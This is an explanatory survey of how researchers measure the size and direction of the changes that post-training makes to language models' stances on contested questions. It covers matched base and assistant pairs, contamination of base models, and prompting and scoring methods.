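# Measuring how far post-training shifts a language model from its base model on contested questions

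## What is being compared, and why measure the size of the change as well as its direction?

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, becoming a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The two models can respond very differently to the same question about abortion, immigration or a border dispute. Researchers have used several methods to measure the difference, but these methods often measure different things.

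### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pre-training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in the training documents.

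Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because the text so far looks like a list of questions. He also prints real output from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gave two sentences about Bush's presidency and stopped.

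A base model tends to continue a political prompt in a particular speaker's voice. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to Instruct, its post-trained version. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with the conservative "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with the progressive "a right, not a privilege". Instruct described Medicare for All as a policy proposal. It called abortion a complex topic and began listing arguments for and against.

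*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, it makes more sense to measure the spread of a base model's possible answers than to ask for a single opinion.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on example prompts paired with good replies, so it learns to reply to a prompt instead of continuing the document. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million such examples.

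The next step in most recipes is preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model.

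Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human preference with a check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the reference. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts at this stage. The tasks are mostly mathematics and code, so there is no obvious reason for this stage to change answers about abortion, though side effects are possible.

The penalty in PPO already measures a kind of distance between models, and Lambert describes developers as having a budget for it. But it doesn't show how far a model has shifted from its base model on contested questions, because it covers whatever prompts the training uses and usually measures distance from a model that has already been fine-tuned.

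The order of the stages varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their saved versions, or checkpoints. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, then a final alignment stage. One variant of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. According to Tam, Llama 3.1 had no reinforcement learning. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train specialist models and then distil them into a single one.

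A base model and the assistant that the same developer made from it, at the same size, form a matched pair. "Post-training" means everything done to turn the base model into the finished assistant, so the distance between the two measures the combined effect of those steps.

### Contested questions

A contested question is one on which people disagree because their values or loyalties differ, not only because they lack facts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which calls for a judgement, with "What is the current immigration rate?", which calls for a number.

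Opinion surveys are the oldest source of contested questions in this research. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of US adults. For each question, it records the probability a model assigns to each answer letter, leaves out the refusal option, and rescales the rest to add up to one. The result is a stance distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the positions on a question.

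Bhatia and colleagues built a set of 550 open-ended prompts, 50 on each of 11 topics, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. They sampled five replies to each prompt and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply supported the position, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these judgements to get a stance distribution over support, neutral and oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

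Disputes between two countries test loyalties more than ideology. In one scenario from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, and B insists that the incursion was deliberate. The model has to pick which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent ran the scenarios over 28 pairs of countries, with each pair in both orders.

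In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) also swap the countries in a fixed story, but they ask for written legal analysis and add controls: invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and real pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models they tested treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on a 15-point scale.

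The choice of questions can greatly change the result, even for a single model. Bladon and Bent found that the post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China over Japan by odds of about 80 to 1, but over Indonesia by only about 2 to 1. A question set heavy on Japan and the United States would make this model look far more partisan than one heavy on Indonesia and Venezuela. Santurkar and colleagues found that views also varied by topic, with generally liberal models expressing conservative views on religion.

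The language of the questions also affects the results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results in English, French and Spanish on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The results differed enough between languages to change how the models ranked.

The answer format also affects the result. Tam points out that an agree-or-disagree item rules out a balanced reply by design. A model that would lay out both sides in free text has to pick one, and the researcher records a lean that might never appear in conversation.

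Researchers also filter their questions, which can affect the size of a shift more than its direction. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios and based their main results on 31. They kept a scenario only if, in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language, the preferred country changed when the question changed from "more justifiably" to "less justifiably". This is a sensible test because a model that simply favored the letter A would fail it. With a looser threshold of 50%, which keeps 75 scenarios, they report effects in the same direction. But the strict filter probably gives larger shifts than the full set would, because it selects the scenarios where country preferences show most clearly.

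Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, filtered the Pew questions differently, keeping only those on which two groups gave different majority answers. For Democrats and Republicans, this left 200 questions. The rule removes many questions that hardly anyone disputes, but it is a bit too strict. It also removes a question that splits both parties sixty to forty the same way, even though people in each party disagree about it.

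### Direction and magnitude

In an invented example, a researcher asks a base model the same yes-or-no question about a contested policy 100 times. Thirty replies amount to a yes, thirty to a no, and forty go off topic without answering. She then asks the post-trained model the same question 100 times. Five replies are a yes, five are a no, and ninety set out both sides without choosing.

The direction of shift is the side the answers move towards. Here the shift has no direction, because yes replies minus no replies is zero both before and after post-training. The magnitude of shift is how much the two stance distributions differ, whichever way they moved. Here it is large enough that anyone who used both models would notice at once. With yes, no, wandering and both sides as separate categories, 90 of the 100 replies would have to change category to turn the first set into the second.

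The magnitude of 90 depends on how the researcher counts the 200 replies. If she groups the wandering replies with the both-sides replies as "neutral", only 50 have to change, so the magnitude is 50. If she counts only the yes and no replies, both models split evenly and the magnitude is 0.

Milder versions of this turn up in real data. Bhatia and colleagues report what DPO did to a model's answers on abortion: support rose by 7 percentage points, opposition by 6, and neutral replies fell by 13. The lean moved by a single point, while 13 points of probability changed place. (They call each of these signed changes a "drift magnitude". In the sense used here, the magnitude would be the 13.)

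A shift can also be very consistent in direction but tiny. If a model's answers move two points to the left on every question in a long survey, the direction of the shift could be highly statistically significant, yet users might never notice the change.

### Distance from the base model and distance from people

The size of a change also depends on the starting point, which has to be the model's own base if we want to know what post-training did. Many papers instead measure the distance from a human population. Santurkar and colleagues compared each model with US adults as a whole and with 60 demographic groups, which shows whose views the model resembles but not how far it moved from its base.

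Suppose the public splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, a base model puts 70% on yes, and its post-trained version puts 30% on yes. Both models are 20 points from the public, so a table of distances from human opinion would show no change, even though the models are 40 points apart.

In general, the distance between two models is at least the difference between their distances from the public, and at most the sum. This range can be very wide. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had matched pairs of base and post-trained models answer 59 Pew economics questions as survey participants. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the base version of Qwen3-14B was on average 0.263 from the human answers, and the post-trained version 0.458. The distance between the two versions could therefore be anything from 0.195 to 0.721.

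Whether post-training moves a model toward or away from human opinion can also depend on the task. In the same pair, the post-trained model was further from human opinion than the base model when both answered as people. But when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the two models to predict what share of people would choose each answer, the post-trained model was slightly closer to the real figures, at 0.213 against 0.236 for the base model.

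Closeness to a population can also mislead, because a model's predictions can be close to the population's answers without having the same most popular answer. *Speak vs. Know: Balancing Behavior and Knowledge Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 66 countries and regions by how well their survey answers match the predictions of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Mongolia comes second because its answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and a flat distribution is never very far from another fairly flat one.

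### Who needs the number

Audits of AI developers' influence need to measure the magnitude of the change as well as its direction, partly because some of that influence is deliberate and aims at balance. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* sets the goal of helping users explore several perspectives on disputed topics, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rules out political bias in any direction. A developer that fully achieved both goals would produce a model that has almost no net lean but behaves very differently from its base, and an audit that reported only the lean would miss this change.

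Auditing only the finished model, as Abboud and colleagues do, can show that it treats countries unevenly, but not whether post-training caused this. Outsiders cannot check the cause for the strongest models because their developers do not release the base versions, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

People who use language models to simulate surveys must choose between a base model and a post-trained one. Grief-Albert and colleagues had each model answer as a member of different groups, such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A market researcher who picked the post-trained model would see the public as much more divided than it is.

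Some researchers want to know where a model's values come from. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, because base models score close to neutral. They concede that a base model might have a preference that their forced-choice test fails to reveal. Liu and colleagues ran into a harder version of this problem when they gave survey questions to three base models before training them on controlled mixtures of opinions. In every question set, the base models picked the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the questions. Liu and colleagues decided that such answers could not count as values and left them out, so their experiment has no usable measurement of where the models started.

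## Which open-weight model pairs can be compared, and is the base really a base?

The distance between a base model and an assistant measures the effect of post-training only if the assistant was trained from that base and the base had not already learned to act like an assistant. The first condition is fairly easy to check for many open-weight models, but the second often fails.

### What makes a pair usable

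The base and the assistant in a matched pair share a developer and a size. Bladon and Bent also wanted at least three families each from Chinese and Western developers, and models small enough to run on one graphics card, which meant 7 to 9 billion parameters (7B to 9B), the adjustable numbers inside a model. Seven families qualified. The one-card limit is a budget constraint, but the sizes within a pair need to match because a gap between a small base and a large assistant could come from size alone.

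Even a model's size can be ambiguous. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists one of Google's models with 4.5B "effective" parameters and 8B in total, so it can appear as a 4B model in one paper and an 8B model in another.

A pair also needs a known lineage, which a shared name doesn't guarantee. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows the OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute made the 7B and 13B bases by merging several versions trained on data in different orders, so no single run produced either released base. For the 1B model, the main download did not match the last checkpoint of the run it supposedly came from, which may explain some of the differences at the start of post-training.

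One base model can also have several post-trained versions. The institute turned Olmo 3 into a Think model that reasons at length, an Instruct model that answers directly, and an RL-Zero model trained without supervised fine-tuning. That gives at least three distances from the base, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

### What developers release

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open-weight releases, which include the final models, from fully open ones, which also include the training data and intermediate checkpoints. In this table, only the Olmo families are fully open.

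| Family and developer | Sizes with both a base and an assistant | Checkpoints from each stage | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Yes | Published |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | 7B, 32B | Yes | Published |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B, 70B, 405B | No | Not published |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 0.5B to 72B | No | Not published |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 8B and 14B, among others; no base at 32B | No | Not published |
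| Gemma 2, 3 and 4 (Google) | 1B to 31B | No | Not published |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 7B | No | Not published |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 9B, among others | No | Not published |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu AI) | 9B, 32B | No | Not published |

Qwen 2.5 covers the widest range of sizes, so it is useful for studying whether the shift grows with scale. But outsiders know little about its base models' training data. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) relied on community discussions for Qwen 2.5's training cutoff date because Alibaba has not confirmed one.

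Without the training data, researchers can still measure how far an assistant is from the released base, but they can't check how much assistant-like text the base was trained on.

### How assistant data gets into a base model

Pre-training data can include conversations with an assistant. Alibaba did something close to this with Qwen2, adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pre-training to improve the model's ability to follow instructions (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It also used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor documents and write new ones.

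Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a finished assistant, wrote some of the pre-training text for Qwen 2.5, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Other Qwen2 assistants scored and filtered documents. For Qwen 3, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen 2.5 to clean up text that a related model had extracted from PDF-like documents, which added trillions of tokens. A Qwen 3 base was therefore trained on a great deal of text that earlier Qwen models wrote, edited or selected.

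Even so, the base does not necessarily inherit an assistant's politics, since a model learns little about immigration from a worked solution to an algebra problem. Bladon and Bent's test did not detect a preference for China in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, whatever it picked up from earlier Qwen assistants.

Olmo 3 shows in more detail how developers add this material. During mid-training, a late phase of pre-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens that included the fine-tuning conversations from Tülu 3 and reasoning traces, some of them from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. They removed the chat template's special markers and separated the messages with blank lines. When they left the markers in, the base model kept printing them, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49.43 to 0. Searching the Olmo 3 mid-training data for chat markers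 would therefore miss these conversations.

Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version without the instruction data and reasoning traces, on the same number of tokens. It averaged 48.8 on their benchmarks, against 50.7 for the full mixture, and did worse in every category. Developers who want good benchmark scores have a reason to include such data, so more recent bases probably contain some of it. The recipe in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for instance, adds synthetic data during mid-training to improve "the starting point for post-training".

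Filtering can change a base model without adding any assistant text. Google filtered the pre-training data for *Gemma 2* (2024) to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", using the same mix of hand-written rules and classifiers as in *Gemma* (2024). The reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 describe similar filtering. If the classifiers treated political abuse as unsafe, the training data for Gemma base models contains proportionally less of it than the open web does. Some of the softening that people attribute to post-training may have happened during pre-training.

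Chatbot replies also enter base models' training data by accident, because people have posted them online since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B often refused harmful requests in a chatbot's style. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, gave short, blunt refusals. The difference is consistent with chatbot text having leaked into the newer models' training data, but it could also arise because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model from a different developer.

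Some evidence suggests that leaked transcripts have little effect by themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied how models come to describe themselves as AI. OLMo 2's pre-training data includes assistant transcripts but almost no examples of the standard denial of consciousness. The model spoke in the first person as an AI by default only with supervised fine-tuning. Her models had at most 1.4B parameters, though, and a larger model might learn more from the same rare examples.

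### The GLM 4 anomaly

Bladon and Bent measured how widely each model's preferences varied from country to country, and one of their seven bases looked very unlike the others. The spread was 19.9 percentage points for the base version of GLM 4 9B, but between 2.4 and 8.9 for the other six. Post-training reduced the spread to 3.8 in GLM 4 and increased it in the six other families.

The GLM 4 base also disfavoured China much more strongly than the other bases did. Bladon and Bent report preferences in log-odds, where zero is neutral and negative values mean a preference against China. The GLM 4 base scored -1.47, or odds of about 4 to 1 against, while the other bases ranged from -0.73 to -0.15. After post-training, GLM 4 scored -0.10.

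Bladon and Bent suspect that the checkpoint had already been trained on instruction-style data, but they could not verify this, and they excluded the checkpoint from their claim that bases are nearly neutral. The same developer had used such data in pre-training before. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) devoted 5% of their pre-training tokens, or about 20 billion of 400 billion, to instruction data from 74 datasets.

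The records for GLM 4 itself are harder to interpret. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists web pages, books, code and research papers among the pre-training sources and does not mention instruction data. It describes "GLM-4-9B" as a model that went through the full post-training pipeline, and reports a score of 84.0 for it on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The developer's download page, *glm-4-9b*, lists the same scores on GSM8K and five other tests, but for the base version.

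The simplest explanation is that the name "GLM-4-9B" refers loosely to both the base and the whole series. Even so, 84.0 is unusually high for a base model of that size. The same page lists 45.8 for the Llama 3 8B base and 79.6 for its post-trained version. Training heavily on worked mathematics problems could produce such a score without any training on political conversations, so the score is only weak evidence for Bladon and Bent's suspicion.

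Instruction data could explain why the base resembles a post-trained model, with a wide spread of preferences, but not why the finished assistant has a narrower spread than any other assistant in the study. The test itself may be part of the reason. When the GLM 4 assistant wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score went from -0.10 to -2.47, so on that version of the test, post-training doesn't seem to have made the model neutral.

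The reason for caution is clearer with the same developer's newer 32B base. According to the repository page *GLM 4*, its pre-training data included "substantial reasoning-type synthetic data".

### What contamination does to the measured distance

Researchers can measure the distance from a released base model to its post-trained version. To capture the full effect of turning a web-text model into an assistant, they would have to measure from a model the developer had trained only on plain web text.

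The rule that linked two models' distances from the public to the distance between them, called the triangle inequality, also bounds the full distance here, for any measure that obeys it:

|d(B,P) − d(W,B)| ≤ d(W,P) ≤ d(B,P) + d(W,B)

Contamination can make the measured distance too large or too small, but by no more than the amount it moved the base. If B and P are 30 points apart and contamination moved the base by 10, the full distance is between 20 and 40 points.

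Early assistant data in the base makes the measured shift too small if it pushes the same way as the later post-training, but can make it too large if it pushes the other way. The second may have happened with GLM 4, whose measured shift on China was about 1.4 log-odds. If an uncontaminated GLM 4 base would have scored within the range of the other six, the full shift would be only 0.05 to 0.63, and most of the measured shift would come from post-training undoing something peculiar to this checkpoint.

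Nobody has W for most model families, so nobody knows d(W,B) for them. Ettinger and colleagues ran the right kind of experiment for estimating it. They compared models mid-trained with and without assistant data, but on benchmarks such as mathematics and coding. Running both models on contested questions would show how far that data moves a model's stance distribution.

### Cleaner bases and their costs

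The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use a base whose training text predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 qualifies, as does Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on a public text collection called the Pile. LLaMA 1 and Pythia also sometimes refuse harmful requests, so a refusal doesn't prove that a base is contaminated.

These older models are poorly suited to this comparison. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeats the instruction. Vicuna, the assistant that Kissane and colleagues paired with it, fails the same-developer test because university researchers made it, not Meta. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that Pythia has no official assistant. Its base models go up to 12B parameters, but the post-trained derivatives listed in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) have only 410M or 1.4B.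 A distance measured on such a pair would have a clean starting point, but it would describe a third party's post-training of a small model.

Researchers can also post-train a base themselves, which gives them a complete record of the post-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this with the Qwen3-14B base and its own mix of 200,000 instruction examples, because outsiders cannot reproduce Alibaba's post-training. This approach can't show what Alibaba's post-training did, and the base has still been trained on text generated by older Qwen models.

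Fully open families are the best choice for most purposes. Their bases may still have been trained on assistant data, as with Olmo 3, but researchers can search the training data and compare checkpoints from before and after mid-training. That comparison gives a rough idea of how far the base moved before post-training, though the shift can't all be attributed to assistant data because mid-training also adds mathematics, code and selected web pages.

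Some open model families share training data, so their results are not fully independent evidence. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 shares seven datasets each with SmolLM3 and Marin 8B, and two large ones with Apertus 8B. If all four shifted in the same way, shared data could be part of the reason.

### Models with unpublished bases

Outsiders cannot use any of these remedies on the strongest models, because the bases of those models remain unpublished. Grief-Albert and colleagues also leave open whether their findings hold for models that large. Their largest pair was Olmo 3 at 32B parameters, while the leading open-weight models in June 2026 ranged from 284B to 1.6 trillion, apart from a few smaller ones from Google.

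In conversation, the gap is narrower than those sizes suggest. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous replies from two models, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 that month, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508. By the usual formula for these ratings, people would prefer Gemma's reply about 42% of the time. Researchers can therefore study a matched pair whose assistant is fairly close to the leading models in conversation.

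But similar quality is weak evidence about how far post-training moved a model on contested questions. Bladon and Bent's seven assistants were all of similar size, and their shifts on China ranged from -2.04 to +3.06 log-odds. A developer's choices about data and training evidently matter a great deal, and outsiders can't see those choices for a closed model. A study of open pairs can show that large shifts happen, but it can't estimate how far Claude or GPT moved, or even in which direction.

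## How can a base model be asked a contested question at all?

A base model continues text, and an answer is only one thing that can follow a question. After "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", it might add five more exam questions, repeat the question, or write a yes from one forum user and a no from the next. To get a stance distribution, a researcher has to write the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation.

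Even then, many replies are unusable. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, had models rate descriptions of people, for example by choosing how close a relationship they could imagine with a particular immigrant. They told the base models to give an option number and ended the prompt with "My response number is". On the immigrant task, 17.6% of replies from the Mistral 7B base were invalid, against 1.5% for its post-trained version. Some replies ignored the format, and others listed several options. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, had the highest rates of invalid replies.

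### Reading the probabilities of the options

In the most common method, the researcher labels the options with letters, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. Dividing each probability by their total gives a stance distribution.

The answer mass is the total probability a model gives to the answer options before rescaling. If it is too low, the rescaled result is meaningless. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.0003 and B a probability of 0.0001. The answer mass is 0.0004, so the model would write something other than A or B in 9,996 cases out of 10,000. Yet the rescaled distribution is 75% to 25%, which looks like a clear preference.

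In Bladon and Bent's test of seven model pairs, the Mistral 7B base had this answer mass, while the other six bases all reached 0.99 or more. Bladon and Bent kept Mistral and flagged every conclusion that depended on it, but treating its base score as missing would be safer.

Answer mass can look low because the researcher looked up the wrong token. In some models, "A" after a space, "A" after an opening bracket and "A" on a new line are all different tokens, so Bladon and Bent added up the probabilities of these variants. Summing did not solve the problem for the post-trained version of Yi 1.5 9B. They report two figures for its summed answer mass, 0.029 and 0.996. The lower one is more plausible, because on the prompt they show in detail, 96% of the probability went to a lone opening bracket and to opening words such as "Given".

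They then put the bracket into the prompt, which raised the answer mass to 1.00 and moved the post-trained Yi model's score on China from -0.22 to -0.72 log-odds. Since the Yi base had scored -0.47, the correction reversed the direction of the measured shift. A low answer mass in either model of a pair can therefore ruin the comparison.

A high answer mass shows that the model is choosing a letter, but it might choose the same letter whatever the question says. The usual remedy is to ask again with the options swapped. Suppose a model has a preference *s* for country X and a pull *b* towards whichever option comes first, and that the two simply add up in log-odds:

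X listed first: log-odds of the first option = b + s

X listed second: log-odds of the first option = b − s

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the pull, and half the difference is *s*. Bladon and Bent do this by averaging log-odds over both orders.

Averaging the probabilities over the two orders gives a different result from averaging the log-odds. If a model has a preference of 1 for X and a pull of 5 towards the first option, both in log-odds, it picks the first option about 99.8% of the time when X is first and 98.2% of the time when X is second. The average probability for X is then 51%, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 73%. Averaging probabilities can therefore almost hide a real preference when the pull towards the first option is strong, and in base models it is often very strong.

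Swapping the order can't detect a model that favours a country's name regardless of the question. Bladon and Bent detect this with a pair of opposite questions, because a real preference has to flip between "more justifiably" and "less justifiably". They dropped DeepSeek-LLM 7B because its base model's scores on the two questions had a correlation of +0.91 across scenarios, when a real preference should produce a negative correlation. The correlation for the post-trained Qwen 2.5 was -0.62.

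Their main 70% filter is a weaker check on base models than it seems. It requires a flip in at least 30 of the 42 combinations of model and language, and half of the 42 come from post-trained models. If all 21 of those flipped, only 9 of the 21 base-model combinations would also need to flip, which is about as many as random answering would produce.

Bladon and Bent also tried a threshold of 90%, which is much more convincing because a scenario then needs 38 flips, at least 17 of them from base models. Eighteen scenarios passed, and on these most of the base models were evidently responding to the question, at least a little. The Qwen 2.5 base scored -0.13 on the same scenarios, nearly the same as before.

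### What remains after randomising the order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested how much a model's survey answers depend on the answer letters and their order. They gave 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions, on topics such as sex, income and health insurance, aren't contested, but they are useful because the real answers are spread very differently from question to question. Americans are split almost evenly by sex, while most answer no when asked if they gave birth in the past year.

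To measure how evenly a model spread its probability across the options, they used normalised entropy, which is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. With the options in their original order, a base model's entropy depended mostly on the model's size and hardly on the question. Larger models spread their probability more evenly.

The reason was a preference for particular letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured "A-bias" by putting the answers in every possible order (or a large sample of orders, for questions with many options), averaging the probability of the letter A, and subtracting the probability expected by chance. With two options, a model that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained models had about as much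 A-bias as base models.

They then separated the effect of the letter from that of its position by sometimes listing option B above option A. Both mattered, but the letter mattered more, and its effect persisted in larger models while the position effect shrank. They suspected that "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which is even more common at the start of a sentence, small models switched to favouring "I". Using labels such as R, S and N reduced the letter bias somewhat but made the position bias considerably worse.

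When averaged over all the answer orders, the base models' answers were almost perfectly even, with a normalised entropy of about 1 for every model size and every question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but they were still not accurate. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but even its answers were nearer to an even split than to the census figures on 19 of the 25 questions. The pattern held across eight other prompt wordings and on opinion surveys, including the Pew polls.

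Part of this evenness comes from averaging. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities over different orders of the answers, so a model that always picks A will show an even split on any two-option question, even if it has a weak preference for one answer. But averaging can't explain the results for the larger base models, which were often close to an even split beforehand.

If the base model always splits its answers evenly, the measured shift is just the assistant's distance from an even split, so it depends only on the assistant's answers.

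Researchers can avoid relying on answer letters by scoring the text of each option. They average the log-probabilities of the tokens in "Strongly agree", for example, and do the same for the other options. Averaging keeps long options from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) uses this method for models that hadn't learned to follow instructions, and cites evidence that the most likely first letter often differs from the answer a model then writes, especially in models that follow instructions poorly. However, scoring the text is biased toward stock phrases, which can be likely after almost any question.

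### Sampling free text and judging it

Researchers can instead let the model write a reply and then work out what stance it takes. For base models, Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question. They had GPT-4o judge the stance of each reply and used the probabilities it assigned to "support", "neutral" and "oppose", so a reply could count as 70% support and 30% neutral.

These three labels are a poor fit for base models. A reply that drifts into a different question would most likely be labeled "neutral", since no other label fits better. The base model would then look more balanced than it is, and the measured shift to an assistant that gives both-sides answers would be too small. A fourth label for replies that don't answer the question would fix this.

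Grief-Albert and colleagues do have such a label. Their judge model matched each free-text reply to one of four survey options or marked it as unusable. On 200 replies, it agreed with a member of the research team 74% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here the chance agreement works out at about 24%.

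Bhatia and colleagues' much higher figure of 92% isn't comparable, because it is raw agreement on three labels, where chance agreement is likely to be higher. Two of the researchers were also verifying GPT-4o's labels, and people tend to accept a reasonable label they are shown. If chance agreement in their sample was 50%, the kappa would be 0.84.

The lower figure partly reflects the difficulty of deciding whether a base model's reply is usable at all. The judge and the human both matched the reply to an option in 146 of the 200 cases, and they agreed in 81% of those. This implies that about 24 of the 52 disagreements were over whether the reply was usable.

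### Staging an interview

Grief-Albert and colleagues got their base models to answer by writing the prompt as an interview transcript. The transcript has the label "INTERVIEWER", the survey question, and then the label "PARTICIPANT" followed by a colon. The model completes the participant's reply without seeing any answer options, so the letters and order of the options can't bias it. To get a Democrat's view, they added an earlier exchange in which the participant identifies as a Democrat.

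They sampled 100 replies per question. The judge could use 82% of those from the Qwen3-14B base, 79% from Olmo 3 7B and 87% from Olmo 3 32B. Base models often continue the interview after answering, so they told the judge to use the first part of the reply if it made sense and ignore the rest.

The unusable replies limit how precisely anyone can measure the base model. If 82% of replies are usable and split evenly between yes and no, 41% of all replies are yes. Had the other 18% been usable, the yes share could have been anywhere from 41% to 59%. That 18-point range is tolerable when measuring a shift of 40 points, but too wide for a shift of 5.

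The interview also changes what is measured, because a base model asked this way produces the views of various imagined participants. To make the comparison fair, Grief-Albert and colleagues told the post-trained models to simulate a survey participant too. This makes sense for people who want to simulate surveys. But someone who asks a chatbot about immigration gets an answer in the assistant's usual voice, and the difference between two sets of simulated participants could be much smaller or larger than the change that user would notice.

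### Putting answered questions in the prompt

A base model is good at continuing a pattern, so a researcher can show it a partly completed questionnaire. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used a voting-advice questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had answered. Each prompt contained one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions, followed by a statement about values, such as the claim that innocent people needn't worry about state security measures. They recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes" and averaged it over all the politicians, so that no single person's politics determined the result.

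Without the examples, "yes" and "no" usually weren't among a base model's ten most likely next tokens. With the examples, those two words received most of the probability. The scores also became stable. Over 50 rewordings of each statement, the Llama 3.1 8B base model's score had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points with the examples. The post-trained version's standard deviation was 16.2 points with the examples and 23.3 without them.

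Stability doesn't show that a model is responding to the question, however. The most stable base of all, OLMo 7B, had a standard deviation of 1.9, and it answered no every single time. (It stopped doing this when the prompt contained fewer examples.)

Haller and colleagues also replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, and the scores stayed about as stable. The examples seem to work mainly by showing the model that it should answer yes or no. But they can also affect the opinions it expresses. The random answers sometimes changed which side the model leaned towards, and the last example in the prompt had an especially strong influence.

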